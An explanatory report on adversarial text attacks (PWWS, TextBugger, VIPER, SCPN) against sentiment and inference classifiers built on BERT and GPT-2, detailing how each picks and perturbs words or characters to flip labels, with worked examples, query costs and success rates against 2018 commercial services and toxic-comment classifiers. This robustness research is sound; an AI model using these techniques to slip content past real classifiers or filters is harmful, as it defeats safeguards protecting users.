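# Four text attacks on classifiers built from pretrained language models: PWWS, TextBugger, VIPER and SCPN compared

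## The classifiers, the two tasks and how an attack is scored

PWWS, TextBugger, VIPER and SCPN are automatic methods for attacking a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into fixed categories such as "positive" and "negative". Each alters a text so that the classifier changes its answer but a human reader would not. PWWS replaces words with synonyms, TextBugger misspells or replaces the most influential words, VIPER exchanges letters for characters that look like them, and SCPN rewrites the sentence in another grammatical form. All four date from 2018 and 2019. *OpenAttack* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2020) combines them in an open-source toolkit, so anyone can run them against their own classifier.

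*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from TextFooler, a related attack. A sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When TextFooler replaced "perfect" with "spotless", the classifier labelled the sentence negative with 100% confidence, though few readers of film reviews would call it negative.

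### From language model to classifier

The model under attack is called the victim classifier. In this report, it is built from a pretrained language model, a neural network that has learned from a large body of text to predict missing or following words. The language model outputs a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, so it needs adapting before it can classify reviews.

The common way is fine-tuning, which continues training on labelled examples and updates all the model's parameters. It works well, but every task needs its own full copy of the model. In *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification*, Yang and Liu (2022) used GPT-2 medium, an OpenAI model with 345 million parameters, and each fine-tuned copy took 725 megabytes.

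Prompting leaves the parameters alone. The user puts some well-chosen words around the input, for instance a question about whether the review is favourable, and reads the model's next word as the label. Prefix-tuning keeps that idea but replaces the chosen words with trainable vectors, which sit at the start of every layer of the network. In Yang and Liu's notation, the activation at position *i* is

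h_i = P_θ[i] if *i* lies in the prefix, and h_i = LM_φ(z_i, h_<i) otherwise.

Here z_i is the *i*-th piece of the input, φ is the language model's own parameters, which stay fixed, and θ is the prefix, which training adjusts. GPT-2 computes from left to right, so everything it computes after the prefix depends on the prefix. Yang and Liu used ten prefix positions in each of 24 layers, and the saved prefix took about 2 megabytes. Training was slower than fine-tuning, taking 100 passes over the sentiment data instead of nine.

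To classify a text, Yang and Liu give the model the text, then a fixed question describing the task, then a separator. The model's prediction at the separator is the label, and training increases the log-probability of the correct label. An attacker can change only the text, not the question or the prefix.

Before any of these computations, a tokenizer cuts the text into units, and how it does so matters a good deal for misspellings. Older classifiers often used a dictionary of whole words, and *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) based part of its attack on that design. There are about 26^n strings of *n* letters, far more than any dictionary holds, so a misspelt word usually falls outside the dictionary and the classifier receives the "unknown" vector shared by all such words. For these classifiers, changing "foolish" to "fo0lish" therefore effectively deletes the word.

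Pretrained models use a subword tokenizer. A common type, byte pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new piece, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Frequent words become one piece and rare strings become several. "Fo0lish" might reach the model as "fo", "0" and "lish", an odd sequence that still carries some trace of the word. GPT-2's tokenizer works on bytes, so it can represent any character, but BERT's works from characters and can replace a word with an "unknown" token if it contains a symbol outside the vocabulary.

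### Film reviews and sentence pairs

SST-2 is a sentiment task built from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which collects sentences from film reviews. The full treebank has 11,855 sentences and 215,154 phrases with human labels, according to *MLP-KAN* (2024). Its annotators used five grades, from strongly negative to strongly positive. The two-label version merges the strong and mild grades and drops the neutral sentences, which leaves 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for validation and 1,821 for testing in the split that *Assessing State-of-the-Art Sentiment Models on State-of-the-Art Sentiment Datasets* (2017) describes. Li and colleagues illustrate their attack with a typical negative sentence, which calls a film "so laddish and juvenile" that only teenage boys could laugh at it. *GLUE* (2018), a benchmark of nine English tasks, helped to make SST-2 standard, and researchers still use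 it. *Towards Improved Sentence Representations using Token Graphs* (2026), for example, tests on it with a small trained classifier on top of a language model.

The other task is natural language inference (NLI). The classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open; the label for the last case is "neutral". The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, SNLI, has about 570,000 such pairs. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, prints three that share one premise, "A person on a horse jumps over a broken down airplane":

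- "A person is outdoors, on a horse" follows from it (entailment).
- "A person is at a diner, ordering an omelette" cannot be true of the same scene (contradiction).
- "A person is training his horse for a competition" might be true (neutral).

The premises are captions of photographs. Crowd workers wrote a hypothesis for each label, according to *Multi-Scales Data Augmentation Approach In Natural Language Inference For Artifacts Mitigation* (2022). The labels are therefore almost perfectly balanced. *Hyperbolic sentence representations for solving Textual Entailment* (2024) reports shares of 33.39%, 33.27% and 33.34%. Random guessing is therefore right about one third of the time, compared with about half on SST-2. An attacker who keeps only the alterations that cause errors can push accuracy far below these rates.

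People do not always agree on these labels. For one hypothesis in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), which introduced SNLI, three of five annotators chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. In such a case the human label is a majority vote, and a small change of wording could change the result.

Attacks on sentence pairs usually leave one of the sentences alone. Yang and Liu, following earlier work, altered only the hypothesis on SNLI.

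### What counts as an adversarial text

Zeng and colleagues give a definition of adversarial text that fits all four attacks. Suppose a classifier *F* correctly predicts the true label *y* of a text *x*, so F(x) = y. An adversarial text is a slightly altered version x′ for which F(x′) ≠ y although the true label is still *y*. If the rewriting turns a bad review into a good one and the classifier's prediction changes to match, the prediction is correct and the new text is not adversarial.

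The original papers differ on how slight the alteration must be. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), who introduced PWWS in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, ask for correct grammar, little change of meaning and no misspellings, since a spell-checker could undo misspellings. Most of TextBugger's output would not meet that standard. In the TextBugger paper, Li and colleagues ask only that a computed similarity between the old and new texts stay above a threshold. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), who introduced SCPN in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, speak only of "label-preserving modifications".

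A program can immediately check whether the classifier's label has changed, but it needs a person to check the human label. Attacks therefore use substitutes such as similarity scores, and how well these work has to be tested.

With three labels, an attack can be targeted, aiming at a particular wrong label such as contradiction, or untargeted, accepting any wrong label. The two are equivalent on SST-2, which has only two labels. The relevant results here are for untargeted attacks.

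### What the attacker can see

Zeng and colleagues sort attacks by the information they need from the classifier they target. A gradient-based attack needs access to the model itself, because it computes how a small change in each word's vector would affect the output. Score-based attacks need only the probabilities for the labels, and decision-based attacks only the final label. A blind attack edits the text without using the classifier at all. Many papers, including *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022), use a coarser division into "white-box" attacks, which have access to the model's parameters, and "black-box" attacks, which include all others.

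PWWS is score-based, and VIPER and SCPN are blind. TextBugger has a gradient version and a score version, so comparisons of its results can be misleading. The toolkit by Morris and colleagues implements the score version, whereas Yang and Liu describe the TextBugger they ran as gradient-based. Reports of TextBugger results should specify the version used.

None of the four attacks is decision-based. If a commercial service returns only a label, PWWS as published has no scores to guide its word changes. Li and colleagues found services that return confidence values, so score access is realistic to assume for some targets. *Learning to Attack* (2020) also says that score-based and decision-based attacks suit real situations better, and that blind attacks struggle to reach high success rates.

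A "blind" attack makes its edits without consulting the classifier, but a test may generate several versions and keep one that works. Iyyer and colleagues, for example, made ten paraphrases of a sentence and counted it as broken if at least one turned a correct answer into a wrong one. This raises the measured success rate a lot. If each paraphrase had a 10% chance of flipping the label, and the chances were independent (which is unrealistic for paraphrases of one sentence), at least one of the ten would succeed with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Each try also uses a query, meaning one call to the victim classifier. In Zeng and colleagues' test, SCPN used 11 queries per input on average and VIPER used three.

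### The measures and how to convert them

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs it still labels correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of originally correct inputs whose label the attack flips. Papers tend to report either accuracy under attack or attack success rate. Yang and Liu give accuracy under attack, while Zeng and colleagues give the success rate on a sample of 1,000 inputs that the classifier had labelled correctly.

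Converting between them takes one assumption, that inputs the classifier already got wrong stay wrong. Let there be *N* test inputs, of which the classifier gets *C* right, and let the attack flip *K* of those. Clean accuracy is C/N, accuracy under attack is (C − K)/N, and their difference is K/N. Dividing by C/N leaves K/C, which is the success rate:

**success rate = (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy**

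If a hypothetical classifier labels 920 of 1,000 sentences correctly and an attack flips 690 of those correct labels, clean accuracy is 92%, accuracy under attack is 23%, and the attack's success rate is (92 − 23)/92 = 75%. If a weaker classifier has 69% clean accuracy and also falls to 23%, the success rate is only 67%. Accuracy under attack is the same for both classifiers, but the success rates differ by eight points, so a comparison between classifiers should also report clean accuracy.

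The assumption holds when the attack skips inputs the classifier already gets wrong. It can fail when a tester applies a blind attack to every input, because some alterations will correct an error by accident. If 20 of the 80 misclassified sentences in the example became right, accuracy under attack would be 25% and the formula would give 73%, two points too low.

The VIPER paper, *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019), uses another measure, the score on altered text divided by the score on clean text. When the score is accuracy, one minus this ratio is the formula above. On the paper's toxic-comment task, the score is the area under a ranking curve, and the ratio cannot be converted to that formula.

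Small differences in accuracy mean little, because sampling alone gives a margin of error of roughly two percentage points either way with 1,821 test sentences, and about three with 1,000 inputs, when accuracy is near one half.

A bigger problem is that success rates depend on which edits an attack is allowed to make. TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing its ready-made attacks directly, because they limit edits differently and a higher success rate may only reflect looser limits. For example, the toolkit's version of TextBugger has to pass a sentence-similarity check, but its version of PWWS does not. Success rates also normally involve no human check, so they count every text that fooled the classifier, even if the edits changed the text's correct label. The number of queries should be reported too, since an attack that is allowed more queries can try more edits. Zeng and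 colleagues capped theirs at 500 per input.

### The four attacks and their first victims

| Attack | Original paper | Unit altered | Information used | Models in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN | Iyyer and colleagues, April 2018 | Whole sentence | None | Bidirectional LSTM |
| TextBugger | Li and colleagues, December 2018 | Words and characters | Gradients or scores | Logistic regression, CNN, LSTM; ten online services and models |
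| VIPER | Eger and colleagues, March 2019 | Characters | None | Mainly bidirectional LSTM taggers and a toxic-comment classifier on ELMo-type word vectors |
| PWWS | Ren and colleagues, July 2019 | Words | Scores | Word and character CNNs, LSTM, bidirectional LSTM |

An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a text one unit after another, and a CNN is a convolutional network, which scans it in short windows. BERT and GPT-2 are transformers, in which each position can draw directly on many others. No transformer is named among the models attacked in the original papers, though the online services did not disclose which models they ran. VIPER's paper tests the model closest to this report's subject, ELMo, which is a pretrained language model but a recurrent one. That paper has no sentiment or NLI task. SCPN's paper has the closest tasks, using the Stanford treebank and a small entailment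 dataset called SICK.

The texts also differed. In one of their two datasets, Li and colleagues attacked film reviews averaging 216 words, which offer many more places to edit than a single SST-2 sentence. A success rate from one of these papers is therefore a poor estimate of the rate against a fine-tuned GPT-2 on SST-2, and could be too high or too low.

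## PWWS: swapping influential words for synonyms

PWWS stands for "probability weighted word saliency". The hard part of a synonym attack is choosing which words to replace and with what. A sentence of *W* words with *T* substitutes for each has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020, *Searching for a Search Method*). A 17-word sentence with three synonyms per word has about 17 billion, far too many to try. PWWS tests each word separately, ranks the words by how much damage their best synonyms do, and makes the replacements in that order.

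### The algorithm

Ren and colleagues start from a text *x* with true label *y*, to which the classifier gives the probability P(y|x). The attack has five steps:

1. For each word w_i, collect all its synonyms from WordNet, a large database that groups English words by meaning. If the word is a named entity, such as a person, a place or a number, add one entity of the same type that is frequent in texts with other labels.
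2. Try each substitute in the text, leaving the other words alone, and keep the one that lowers the probability of the true label most. If x*_i is the text with that substitute, the drop is ΔP_i = P(y|x) − P(y|x*_i).
3. Put an "unknown" token in place of w_i and measure the drop again. This is the word's saliency, S_i = P(y|x) − P(y|x̂_i), where x̂_i is the text with the unknown token.
4. Score each word as H_i = softmax(S)_i × ΔP_i, where softmax(S)_i = e^(S_i) / Σ_k e^(S_k).
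5. Make the replacements in descending order of H, keeping the earlier ones in place, and stop as soon as the label changes.

Saliency estimates how much the classifier relies on the original word, and ΔP measures how much the best substitute lowers the probability of the correct class. The attacker needs both an important word and a usable substitute. WordNet has no synonym for "pie", for example, so PWWS cannot replace that word however much the classifier relies on it.

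PWWS chooses every substitute by trying synonyms in the unaltered text. This saves queries, but replacements that work well separately may work badly together. The version that Yoo and colleagues tested tries the synonyms again in the partly altered text before each replacement.

The rule for named entities requires the attacker to have a collection of labelled texts as well as the classifier's probabilities, so TextAttack leaves it out of its version of PWWS. The rule can also change what a text says. In negative film reviews, Ren and colleagues replaced numbers with 7, the most frequent number in the positive ones. This harmlessly changed "three attempts" to get through a film to "7 attempts" in one review, but in another it replaced the reviewer's rating of "1/10" with "7".

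### A worked example

Suppose a classifier gives the text "superb funny film" a 0.90 probability of being positive. All the numbers here are invented.

| Word | Saliency | Softmax weight | Best substitute | ΔP | Score H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.35 | 0.389 | brilliant | 0.15 | 0.058 |
| funny | 0.20 | 0.335 | laughable | 0.30 | 0.100 |
| film | 0.01 | 0.277 | picture | 0.02 | 0.006 |

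PWWS replaces "funny" first, although "superb" is more salient. The drop for "funny" is larger than its saliency because swapping in "laughable" removes a favourable word and adds an unfavourable one. The probability falls to 0.60, so the label is still positive, and PWWS goes on to replace "superb". If the two drops are additive, the probability falls to 0.45 and the label flips without a change to "film".

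The saliency of "superb" is 35 times that of "film", but its softmax weight is only 1.4 times as large. The ratio of two weights is e^(S_i − S_j). Both saliencies are drops from the same starting probability, so they can differ by at most 1, and no weight can be more than *e*, or about 2.7, times another. ΔP varies much more, and is 15 times as large for "funny" as for "film". ΔP therefore largely determines the order, and saliency matters mainly between words with similar ΔP. For "superb" to go first, its ΔP would have to exceed 0.26.

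Yoo and colleagues' measurements on BERT fit this. On MR, a dataset of single sentences from film reviews that is similar to SST-2, replacing words in random order succeeded on 53.4% of inputs. Ranking words by the unknown-token test alone gave 55.6%, and the PWWS ranking gave 58.2%. With 500 inputs these gaps are within sampling error, but the three methods came in the same order on SNLI and on Yelp reviews.

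TextAttack's code differs slightly from the published formula. It multiplies the softmax weight by one minus the true label's probability after the swap, while the paper multiplies it by the drop in that probability. This adds the same constant to every word's ΔP (0.10 in the example above) and makes little difference when the classifier starts out confident. The code also inserts BERT's marker for unknown words as literal text. GPT-2's tokenizer has no such marker and would split it into ordinary pieces, so the saliencies would measure the effect of a strange string. This should affect the ranking only a little, because the softmax is so flat.

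### The number of queries

For a text of *W* words with *T* synonyms each, PWWS needs one query for the original text, *W* for the saliencies, *W* × *T* for the substitutes and one for each replacement. In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) found about three WordNet synonyms per word. An average SST-2 sentence has 17 words, so an attack should take roughly 1 + 17 + 52 queries plus one or two for replacements, or about 72. An eight-word SNLI hypothesis should take about 35.

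Yoo and colleagues measured 71 queries on MR and 42 on SNLI, counting successful attacks on BERT. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, counted about 140 on the same kind of sentence, and Zhu, Zhao and Wu (2023), in *BeamAttack*, counted 285. Yoo and colleagues' counts are probably lower partly because they filtered out substitutes with the wrong part of speech or too low a similarity, so the attack had fewer to try.

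The number of queries PWWS needs grows in proportion to the length of the text. Belde and colleagues needed about 1,400 to 1,500 queries for IMDB film reviews averaging 215 words. A limit of 500 queries, as in Zeng and colleagues' comparison, is enough for most single sentences but would cut short many attacks on full reviews.

For single sentences, the PWWS ranking may not be worth the queries it takes. A plain greedy search skips the ranking. It tries every substitute for every word, makes the best replacement, and repeats. The number of queries grows with the square of the text's length, but short texts need few rounds. On SNLI, Yoo and colleagues' greedy search succeeded slightly more often than PWWS, 49.6% against 49.1%, with 19 queries instead of 42. On the much longer Yelp reviews, it succeeded 63.2% of the time against 58.2% for PWWS, but took 1,480 queries instead of 395. Newer attacks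 need even fewer queries. The reinforcement learning attack in *RL-ATTACK* (2026) reduced BERT's accuracy on SNLI to about 2% with an average of 13 queries.

### Results in the original paper

Ren and colleagues attacked classifiers for film reviews (IMDB, two labels), news items (AG's News, four topics) and questions with their answers (Yahoo! Answers, ten topics). They generated 2,000 altered texts with each method. The success rates below are calculated from the two accuracies.

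| Dataset | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Success rate | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Word CNN | 86.6% | 5.5% | 94% | 3.8% |
| IMDB | Bidirectional LSTM | 84.9% | 2.0% | 98% | 3.4% |
| AG's News | Character CNN | 89.7% | 56.3% | 37% | 18.9% |
| AG's News | Word CNN | 90.6% | 56.7% | 37% | 16.8% |
| Yahoo! Answers | LSTM | 92.0% | 53.0% | 42% | 35.1% |
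| Yahoo! Answers | Word CNN | 96.0% | 57.7% | 40% | 25.4% |

The attack almost always worked on film reviews but failed on most topic texts, even though it replaced many more words in them. Ren and colleagues attributed this to the larger number of labels. That cannot be the whole explanation, because when Meng and Wattenhofer (2020) ran PWWS on AG's News for *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, it succeeded on 86% of inputs with a CNN and 80% with a recurrent network. Their IMDB rates, 89% and 84%, were much closer to those Ren and colleagues reported.

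The two papers also give different average lengths for the news items, 278.6 words in Ren and colleagues and 43 in Meng and Wattenhofer. The larger figure is probably a character count, because 43 words of news text come to roughly 280 characters. If so, PWWS replaced seven or eight words per news item in the original test, rather than about fifty.

Comparisons with simpler methods show how much PWWS gains from its choice of synonyms and how much from the order in which it replaces words. On the IMDB word CNN, random synonyms left 45.4% accuracy. Choosing the most damaging synonym for each word and replacing words from the beginning of the text to the end left 10.0%, and using the PWWS order left 5.5%. Most of the improvement over random synonyms came from the choice of synonym. The order mattered more for the number of edits, since working from beginning to end replaced 15.1% of the words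 and PWWS replaced 3.8%. None of these methods limited the number of replacements, so even with a poor order, an attack could continue until it had used every damaging synonym. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) also reports that PWWS beat random synonyms in most comparisons on SST-2 and IMDB.

In some cases, a single replacement changed the classifier's prediction. Replacing "nuclear" with "atomic" in a news item about South Korean scientists caused the character CNN to label it world news instead of science and technology. In a film review, replacing "funny" with "laughable" changed the prediction from positive with 97% confidence to negative with 75% confidence. "Laughable" is less kind than "funny", but the review goes on to recommend the film highly, so a reader would still call it positive.

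Ren and colleagues also asked six crowd workers to label 100 clean and 100 altered texts for each of three classifiers. On the film reviews, the workers' accuracy fell from 98% to 93% for the CNN's texts, while the CNN's own accuracy fell from 99% to 22%. For the LSTM's texts, the workers' accuracy fell from 93% to 88% and the LSTM's from 86% to 12%. On news items, the workers' accuracy was only 64% on clean texts and 58% on altered ones. They also rated the altered texts as somewhat more likely to be machine-written, for example 2.5 against 1.8 on a five-point scale for the CNN's reviews.

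This is good evidence that the altered reviews mostly kept their labels, but it does not apply well to SST-2. A review of several hundred words still contains plenty of other clues to the writer's opinion after 4% of its words are replaced, while the sentiment of a 17-word sentence may depend on a single adjective.

### PWWS against BERT

Later researchers ran PWWS on BERT for both tasks. Their success rates differ widely, mainly because they allowed different edits:

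| Test | Limits on the edits | Film-review sentences | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zang and colleagues | At most 25% of words changed; only the hypothesis on SNLI | 64.6% (SST-2) | 52.7% |
| Yoo and colleagues | Same part of speech; high sentence similarity | 58.2% (MR) | 49.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues | TextAttack's version, with no similarity check | 81.5% (MR) | 98.4% |

Zang and colleagues' test most closely matches SST-2 and SNLI as described earlier. They fine-tuned BERT to clean accuracies of 90.3% and 89.6%, respectively, then attacked 1,000 correctly classified inputs from each dataset. PWWS, which they list as "Synonym+Greedy", succeeded on 64.6% of the SST-2 inputs, which would leave BERT with about 32% accuracy if the sample was representative. Successful SST-2 attacks changed 8.5% of the words, or one or two in a typical sentence. A bidirectional LSTM was somewhat easier to fool,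 with success rates of 73.3% on SST-2 and 57.7% on SNLI, so BERT's pretraining seems to have helped only a little.

The SNLI figures of 52.7% and 98.4% are both for PWWS on BERT, but the attacks were set up differently. Zang and colleagues ran a targeted attack, which is harder than an untargeted one when there are three labels. They also protected the premise, whereas TextAttack's PWWS allows changes to it and forbids only changes to very common words and repeated changes to the same word. An attacker who can edit both sentences has more words to choose from and can break the relation between them by changing either one. It is not clear how much each difference contributed to the gap.

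The success rate of PWWS depends on the source of substitutes as much as on the classifier. Yoo and colleagues kept the PWWS ranking and the same BERT classifier for SNLI, but changed where the substitutes came from and the checks on them. The attack succeeded 19.8% of the time with words that had similar vectors, 49.1% with WordNet and 86.9% with HowNet, a database that describes words by small units of meaning and offers many more substitutes.

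PWWS can also fail on a sentence even when some combination of the available synonyms would fool the classifier. Zang and colleagues kept the WordNet substitutes but replaced the greedy search with particle swarm optimization, which improves a population of altered texts over many rounds. This raised the success rate against BERT from 64.6% to 80.9% on SST-2 and from 52.7% to 62.6% on SNLI.

Newer models do not clearly resist the attack better. Belde and colleagues compared DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with DeBERTa, a later and stronger model. On IMDB, PWWS fooled DistilBERT every time and DeBERTa only 56% of the time. The gap was much smaller on Yelp reviews, where the rates were 99% and 97%, and on short film-review sentences, where they were 86% and 81%.

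An attacker without access to probabilities can still use PWWS by attacking a different model and reusing the altered texts. When Zang and colleagues gave BERT the texts that had fooled their LSTM, BERT labelled 64.9% correctly on SST-2 and 65.3% on SNLI, so about a third of the texts fooled both models.

### Synonyms for the wrong sense

WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS pools them all. It then picks the synonym that most lowers the classifier's probability for the correct class. A synonym that fits the sentence often barely changes this probability, so PWWS probably favours words that do not fit.

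One SST-2 sentence in Zang and colleagues' paper praises actors so charismatic that one would happily listen to them "reading the phone book". PWWS replaced "reading" with "take", and the label changed from positive to negative. "Take" is a synonym of "read" only in the sense of studying a subject, as in taking history at university, so the new sentence is odd. It is also ungrammatical, because "take" lacks the "-ing" ending. A reader would probably still recognise the sentence as praise.

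Zhu and colleagues give a worse example, in which "generates an enormous feeling of empathy for its characters" became "render an enormous smell of empathy for its eccentric". "Feeling" and "smell" can both mean the atmosphere of a place, and "character" and "eccentric" can both mean an odd person, but the sentence uses neither sense. In the original paper, "a great show" became "a big show", and the toy brand My Little Pony became "My Little Jigger", because a pony and a jigger are both small measures for spirits.

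Some of these changes alter the meaning of the text. In a negative IMDB review, PWWS replaced "worst" with "tough" in "one of the worst films", which removes the clearest sign of the writer's opinion. In another it weakened "best" to "respectable". When Zang and colleagues had crowd workers label the altered SST-2 sentences from the attack on BERT, 66.5% kept their original label, compared with 90% of unaltered sentences.

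Yoo and colleagues required each substitute to have the same part of speech as the original word, which removes some bad substitutes but not all. "Get" and "puzzle" are both verbs, and both can mean "baffle". In one SNLI hypothesis about a couple, PWWS changed "get their pictures taken" to "puzzle their pictures taken".

### Why one word can change an inference label

In that example, the premise describes a bride and groom posing for a photographer while two boys watch. The original hypothesis followed from the premise, but after the swap the classifier predicted "contradiction". The new hypothesis hardly means anything, so it is hard to say what the correct label is or whether the classifier made an error.

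Swapping a word for a synonym is more likely to change the correct label in inference than in sentiment analysis, because a hypothesis follows from a premise only if the premise supports every part of it. Take the SNLI premise quoted earlier, in which a person on a horse jumps over a broken-down airplane, and the hypothesis "A person is outdoors, on a horse". WordNet lists "sawhorse" as a synonym of "horse". If an attack made that swap, the hypothesis would no longer follow from the premise. A classifier that stopped predicting "entailment" would be right, but the attack would be counted as a success. In a film review, an odd noun seldom changes whether the review is positive or negative.

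Even a close synonym can cause this problem if its meaning is narrower than the original word's. If the premise describes children playing, "children are playing" follows from it, but "boys are playing" does not. The reverse swap, from "boys" to "children", keeps the entailment. Contradictions are more likely to survive a swap, because one conflict between the sentences is enough and changing a word elsewhere in the hypothesis leaves it in place. A tester can therefore report success rates separately for each original label and check the entailment pairs first.

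The named-entity rule is especially risky for NLI. Replacing one city with another rarely changes whether a review is favourable, but it can turn an entailed hypothesis into a false one. Changing a number can do the same. If the premise mentions two boys and the attack changes "two boys" in the hypothesis to "7 boys", the correct label changes too. An NLI test should therefore leave the rule out, as TextAttack's version of PWWS does.

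## TextBugger: misspelling or replacing the words that matter most

PWWS can replace a word only if WordNet has a synonym for it. TextBugger can also misspell the word, so it can target nearly every word in a text. Li and colleagues call the altered words "bugs". The attack ranks the words by their influence on the classifier, tries several bugs for the most influential word and keeps the most damaging one. It then repeats this down the ranking until the label changes.

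### Ranking the words

An attacker who has the model's parameters can rank the words with gradients. If F_y(x) is the classifier's confidence in the true label *y*, the importance of word x_i is

C_i = ∂F_y(x) / ∂x_i

This derivative measures how fast the confidence changes when the word's vector changes slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all the words, so the ranking takes little compute, and Li and colleagues could produce hundreds of altered texts per second. Their classifiers used word vectors of 300 numbers, so the derivative for a word is also a vector. Before sorting the words, a programmer has to reduce each derivative to one number, such as its length, a step the formula omits.

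Without gradients, TextBugger ranks the sentences first. It gives each sentence to the classifier separately and drops any whose label differs from that of the whole text. It then sorts the rest by confidence, highest first. The reasoning is that most sentences in a review describe facts and only a few carry the opinion. Within a sentence, a word's importance is the confidence lost when the attacker deletes it:

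C_j = F_y(w_1, …, w_m) − F_y(w_1, …, w_(j−1), w_(j+1), …, w_m)

This is close to the saliency in PWWS, which replaces the word with an "unknown" token instead of deleting it. SST-2 inputs are single sentences, so the sentence ranking has no effect on them.

Both versions use the classifier's confidence to choose among the bugs, so even the gradient version has to query the classifier. After each replacement, TextBugger encodes the original and altered texts with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a vector. It measures their similarity as the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If the similarity falls to 0.8 or below, the attack on that text fails, and the published algorithm does not go back to try a milder bug.

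### The five edits

Li and colleagues illustrate the edits with three words that often appear in bad reviews:

| Edit | "foolish" | "awfully" | "cliches" | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a space | f oolish | awfull y | clich es | Words of fewer than six letters |
| Delete a letter | folish | awfuly | clichs | Not the first or last letter |
| Swap two adjacent letters | fooilsh | awfluly | clcihes | Words of more than four letters; not the first or last letter |
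| Substitute a character | fo0lish | awfu1ly | c1iches | A look-alike or a neighbouring key, such as "n" for "m" |
| Substitute a word | silly | terribly | cliche | One of the five nearest words in GloVe |

The length limit on inserting spaces exists because a long word might split into two real words. All three example words have seven letters, so the first row of examples breaks this limit. Under the stated limits, only five-letter words are eligible for all five edits.

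GloVe is a set of word vectors that Stanford researchers computed from which words tend to occur near each other. Li and colleagues chose it because in some other vector sets, such as word2vec, "better" is among the nearest neighbours of "worst", and swapping one for the other would reverse the meaning of a review. But opposites occur in similar contexts, so GloVe can also place them close together, and it is doubtful that its neighbours are as safe as Li and colleagues believe.

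The four misspellings are meant to push a word out of an older classifier's fixed word list. TextBugger's most frequent edits suggest that they worked this way. Common typing errors appear often enough on the web to have their own vectors, but a word with a digit in the middle probably does not. Character substitution was the most frequent edit against IBM's sentiment service, Facebook's fastText and all the toxic-comment classifiers in the paper, while inserting a space was the most frequent against the Microsoft and Amazon services. Changing capitalization can also help. One of six edits that fooled a CNN changed "no" to "No", which probably worked because the word vectors were case-sensitive.

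### One review, step by step

Li and colleagues print a four-sentence film review that Amazon's service labelled negative with 100% confidence. After three edits, the service labelled it positive with 89% confidence. The reviewer, a fan of Jodie Foster, had high expectations because she made the film between two Oscar-winning performances. In the third sentence, which begins with "Unfortunately", the reviewer calls the film "terrible", and in the last, the script "really weak".

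Suppose the service labels the first two sentences positive when each is classified on its own. TextBugger skips them and works on the two complaints. It deletes their words one at a time and finds that "terrible", "Unfortunately" and "weak" matter most. The table shows the confidence in "negative" after each possible edit, with earlier edits kept in place. The edits in bold and the final confidence come from the published example, and the other edits and numbers are invented.

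| Word | Space | Deletion | Swap | Character | Near word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | too long | terible, 0.93 | terrbile, 0.88 | **terrib1e**, 0.81 | horrible, 0.99 |
| Unfortunately | too long | Unfortunatly, 0.74 | Unfortuantely, 0.70 | **Unf0rtunately**, 0.62 | Sadly, 0.78 |
| weak | **wea k**, 0.11 | wek, 0.35 | too short | we@k, 0.20 | poor, 0.58 |

After the second edit, the confidence in "negative" is still above 0.5, so the attack continues. Splitting "weak" reduces the confidence to 0.11 and the label flips. The near words have little effect in this example because "horrible" is as negative as "terrible". Good synonyms usually have this problem, which helps explain why TextBugger rarely chose near words in the original tests.

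If TextBugger tries one version of each edit, the attack takes 43 queries: one for the full review, four for the sentences, 26 for the deletions and 12 for the edits. PWWS would need about 250 queries for the same 61 words, because it tries synonyms for every word before it replaces any.

The published example does not quite match the published algorithm, which edits every word of one sentence before starting on the next. Both complaints in the altered review contain unchanged words, so the program Li and colleagues ran presumably skipped words with little influence.

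### Results on the classifiers of 2018

Li and colleagues ran the gradient version on three classifiers that they had trained themselves and the score version on ten online services and models. The texts were IMDB reviews and the shorter review snippets in MR. These are the results for their own classifiers and five of the other ten:

| Target | Clean accuracy, IMDB | Success, IMDB | Words altered, IMDB | Success, MR | Words altered, MR |
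|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.1% | 95.2% | 4.9% | 92.7% | 6.1% |
| CNN | 89.4% | 90.5% | 4.2% | 85.1% | 9.8% |
| LSTM | 90.7% | 86.7% | 6.9% | 80.2% | 10.2% |
| Amazon | 75.3% | 100% | 1.2% | 95.7% | 4.8% |
| Microsoft | 89.6% | 100% | 5.7% | 96.8% | 4.2% |
| IBM | 89.6% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 98.8% | 4.6% |
| Google | 85.3% | 70.1% | 1.9% | 86.9% | 3.8% |
| fastText | 86.7% | 85.4% | 5.0% | 65.5% | 3.9% |

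Amazon's service was the easiest target. TextBugger flipped the label of every IMDB review that the service had classified correctly, taking 4.61 seconds per review on average. It changed 1.2% of the words, or two to three in a typical review, and the altered reviews had an average similarity of 97% to the originals. The companies told Li and colleagues that they would fix the weakness in their next versions, so these rates describe the services as they were in 2018.

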